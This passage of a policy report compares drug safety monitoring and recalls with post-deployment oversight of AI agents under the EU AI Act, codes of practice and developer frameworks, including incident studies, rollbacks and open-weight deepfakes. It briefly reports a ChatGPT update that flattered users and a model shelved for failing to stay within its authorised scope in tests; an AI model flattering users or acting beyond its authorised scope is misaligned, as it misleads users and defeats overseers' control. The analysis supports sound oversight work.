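| Person in charge | Head of product safety, who can cut permissions without the sales department's consent |

The rule for restricting permissions is the most important entry. The FDA's experience with required studies shows that a company may be in no hurry to finish one while sales continue. Under this rule, missing a deadline makes the product less convenient, so the developer has a reason to finish on time.

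The approval rule also needs a condition for lifting it. The developer could lift it if the trial rules out, with 95% confidence, one extra material error per 100 companies. With 4,000 companies in each group and an ordinary error rate of 2%, an agent that added no errors would pass this test about nine times in ten, and one that added one error per 100 companies would pass about once in 40. The companies in the trial have to stay exempt from the approval rule so that the trial can measure what unrestricted use does after six months. They would need to know about the exemption and agree to it.

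No study yet covers the second item of missing information, companies where several agents share the accounts. A regulator reading the plan would see this gap and could ask for a study.

### What AI companies have to plan

The closest legal equivalent to a drug's risk management plan is the monitoring plan required by Article 72 of the EU AI Act. Providers of high-risk AI systems must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. The original Act required the European Commission to prescribe a template for the plan by February 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that companies could fit the plan to their own organisation. The high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses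 such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives an earlier date, 2 August 2026, for monitoring some regulated products. But the amended Act also postpones the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so Article 72 appears to cover no systems until those rules take effect.

Even after those dates, the rules for high-risk systems won't cover many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and bookkeeping isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Products that go on sale before the rules apply are also exempt until their developers make a significant change to the design. A hiring agent that goes on sale in November 2027, for example, would qualify for this exemption. How long a product that changes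 every month stays exempt will depend largely on what counts as significant.

Spain's AI supervisory agency has published advice on what a plan should contain, summarised in Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. The agency recommends continuous indicators, automatic alerts and regular tests of speed and accuracy. These would detect a sudden drop in a hiring agent's accuracy, but they would miss an agent that has rejected good applicants since its first day, unless someone finds out how those applicants did elsewhere.

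Measure 3.5 of the EU's code of practice covers the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Companies that sign the code agree to watch for evidence of *systemic risks*, meaning very large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. They can draw on user feedback, reporting channels, and monitoring of public forums. Mengesha and colleagues found that neither Article 72 nor Measure 3.5 specifies an analytical method. A developer could apparently comply by counting complaints, without dividing the count by usage or allowing for harms that have yet to surface.

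The code is more specific about who is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a signatory must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Drug law is simpler, requiring every company that sells a medicine in the EU to name one qualified person who is responsible for the company's safety monitoring.

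Developers' safety frameworks come closest to a plan with rules for action. OpenAI's, for example, sets capability thresholds in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and requires safeguards once a model reaches them. Anthropic's has included written Risk Reports since February 2026. But the thresholds depend mainly on what a model can do in tests, so an agent could misfile equipment any number of times without crossing one. A drug's risk management plan also tracks what happens to users.

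### How known incidents fare against these duties

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) compared 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database with nine duties from the AI Act, EU data protection law, and a voluntary American framework. They chose incidents from 2020 to 2026 and left out scams and other deliberate misuse. They then used a program to search the incident reports for evidence that anyone had fulfilled each duty.

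In 77.1% of the incidents, it classified the provider as not having done the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Of the incidents where the duty to report serious harm seemed relevant, 82.9% showed no sign of a report. Companies did react once the harm was public, with some kind of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of the incidents.

These figures don't show that anyone broke the law. Article 72 didn't apply to these systems at the time, and a company may monitor its product without any journalist mentioning it. The keyword search also can't reliably distinguish a permanent withdrawal from a short suspension.

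Mumtaz and colleagues give the most emphasis to another result. Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of those 24, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with the AI Act, compared with 5.3% of the rest. This comparison is partly circular, because the program used how an incident was detected as evidence of monitoring. The count of 24 alone is more informative. Outsiders found the other 95% of incidents, although the database would not include problems that companies fixed quietly.

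### From warning to withdrawal

When a signal looks real, a drug regulator can warn doctors, restrict the medicine's use, or take it off the market. A developer has similar options and can also restore an earlier version of the agent, which has no equivalent in medicine. All of these options are less effective when the harm develops slowly.

| Step | What the developer does | Weakness with delayed harm |
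|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells customers which work to check | Former customers may not hear of it |
| Narrower permissions | Requires approval for risky actions | Leaves past errors in place |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier release | The earlier release may have the same fault |
| Withdrawal | Ends the service | The agent's code and accounts stay in use |

In the best-known rollback, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, changed the model's standing instructions on the 27th, and began restoring the previous version on the 28th. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a sample of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

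Rollback worked because the fault was new and obvious. The previous version had been in use only days earlier, and nobody had reason to think it was worse. If the bookkeeping agent's fault is discovered after eleven monthly releases, the developer would have to go back almost a year and lose every security fix made since then. The old release might misfile equipment too.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report citing the *Wall Street Journal*. This is more like a drug company abandoning a medicine before approval than withdrawing one from the market. The decision is evidence that a developer will give up a launch over a bad test result, but we can infer little from it about whether the company would notice, or act on, a harm that appears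 only after months of use.

None of the four steps repairs work that the agent has already done. After doctors stopped prescribing diethylstilbestrol, the daughters who had been exposed to it still needed examinations for decades. Likewise, after withdrawing the coding agent, the developer would have to find the shops still running its faulty access checks, tell them which files to inspect, and supply a correction. It should also keep a copy of the withdrawn model so that investigators can rerun it.

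If a developer refuses to act, the EU's AI Office has considerable powers, at least on paper. Under the Digital Omnibus, it supervises most systems whose developer also makes the underlying model. It can order a company to preserve data, make the company's promises legally binding, and withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act. Daily penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover.

Timing limits these powers. A national authority that asks the AI Office to step in may wait up to four months to hear whether it will. An order to preserve data can't bring back logs that the company has already deleted. The AI Office also has only five years to penalise an infringement, counted from the day the company commits it or, if it continues, from the day it ends. Most slow accounting errors would surface within that period, but a harm that took as long to appear as those of diethylstilbestrol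 would not.

### When anyone can download the model

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. Some companies publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone can then copy the model and run it on their own machines. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The old version remains usable for as long as someone keeps a copy, whereas leftover stock of a recalled medicine eventually runs out or expires.

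Abraham and colleagues studied a case of this kind, the fake images and videos called deepfakes. They took 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering March 2017 to September 2025, and adjusted the monthly counts for public attention and for the popularity of deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The adjusted risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

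After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its whole programme, because it alone controlled the fleet and needed permits to run it. By contrast, no authority could recall deepfake tools that users had copied thousands of times.

The date of the jump is less certain than the general point. Abraham and colleagues link it to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appeared on GitHub only in 2023, and the unadjusted counts stayed near zero until that year. Counting from January 2023 gives 33 months, still a long time without a recovery.

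The places where people share or run a model are the best remaining points of control. A hosting site can delete the model, a cloud company can refuse to run it, and an accounting program can block agents that use it. In the deepfake study, risk fell after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020, while later international declarations and laws had no measurable benefit. This is weak evidence that platform rules work, because there were hardly any incidents to prevent in 2020.

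EU law now takes a similar route with sexual deepfakes. From 2 December 2026, it bans using any system to produce them without the subject's consent. It also bans selling a system made for that purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such deepfakes and lacks reasonable safeguards. When someone gets around the safeguards, the developer must take whatever corrective measures are reasonable given how it released the system. Developers who publish their weights can do less after release, so the law will probably require less of them at that stage, and it makes sense to demand more of them beforehand. For a harm that takes a year to appear, a developer could offer the model only through its own servers until the first yearly audit, then publish the weights.

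### The cost of acting on a false signal

Acting too readily also does harm. Bendectin, a medicine for morning sickness, faced hundreds of lawsuits over birth defects in the years after thalidomide. Large studies found no increase in malformations, but the manufacturer withdrew it in 1983 because of the cost of defending it in court. Hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy then rose. The FDA did not approve the same combination of ingredients again until 2013.

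Restrictions can also outlast their usefulness. In 2025 the FDA ended a programme that had tied each prescription of the schizophrenia drug clozapine to the reporting of blood tests. The agency concluded that the programme was no longer necessary and that ending it would make the drug easier to get.

For an agent, the right response depends on how likely the signal is to be real and how much each action costs. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the bookkeeping agent has a serious new fault, and checking will take three months. If the fault is real, it will cost customers $6 million in that time. Requiring approval for purchases costs $300,000 in staff time and prevents 80% of the damage. Withdrawing the agent prevents all of it but costs customers $3 million because they have to do the work themselves.

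| Action for three months | Cost if the signal is false | Cost if it is real | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $6 million | $1.8 million |
| Approval for purchases | $0.3 million | $1.5 million | $0.66 million |
| Withdrawal | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |

Requiring approval is the best choice here, and withdrawal is worse than doing nothing. If the fault could cost ten times as much, the expected cost would be $18 million for doing nothing and $3.9 million for requiring approval. Withdrawal would then be the cheapest option, even though the signal is probably false.

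The case for an early, minimally disruptive restriction is stronger when errors take a long time to find. If finding an error takes seven months and the agent's workload is steady, customers' accounts already contain about seven months of errors when the first one is found. Three more months of checking without a restriction would raise that to about ten. The restriction should have an end date that only new evidence can extend, so that a false alarm doesn't become a permanent rule.
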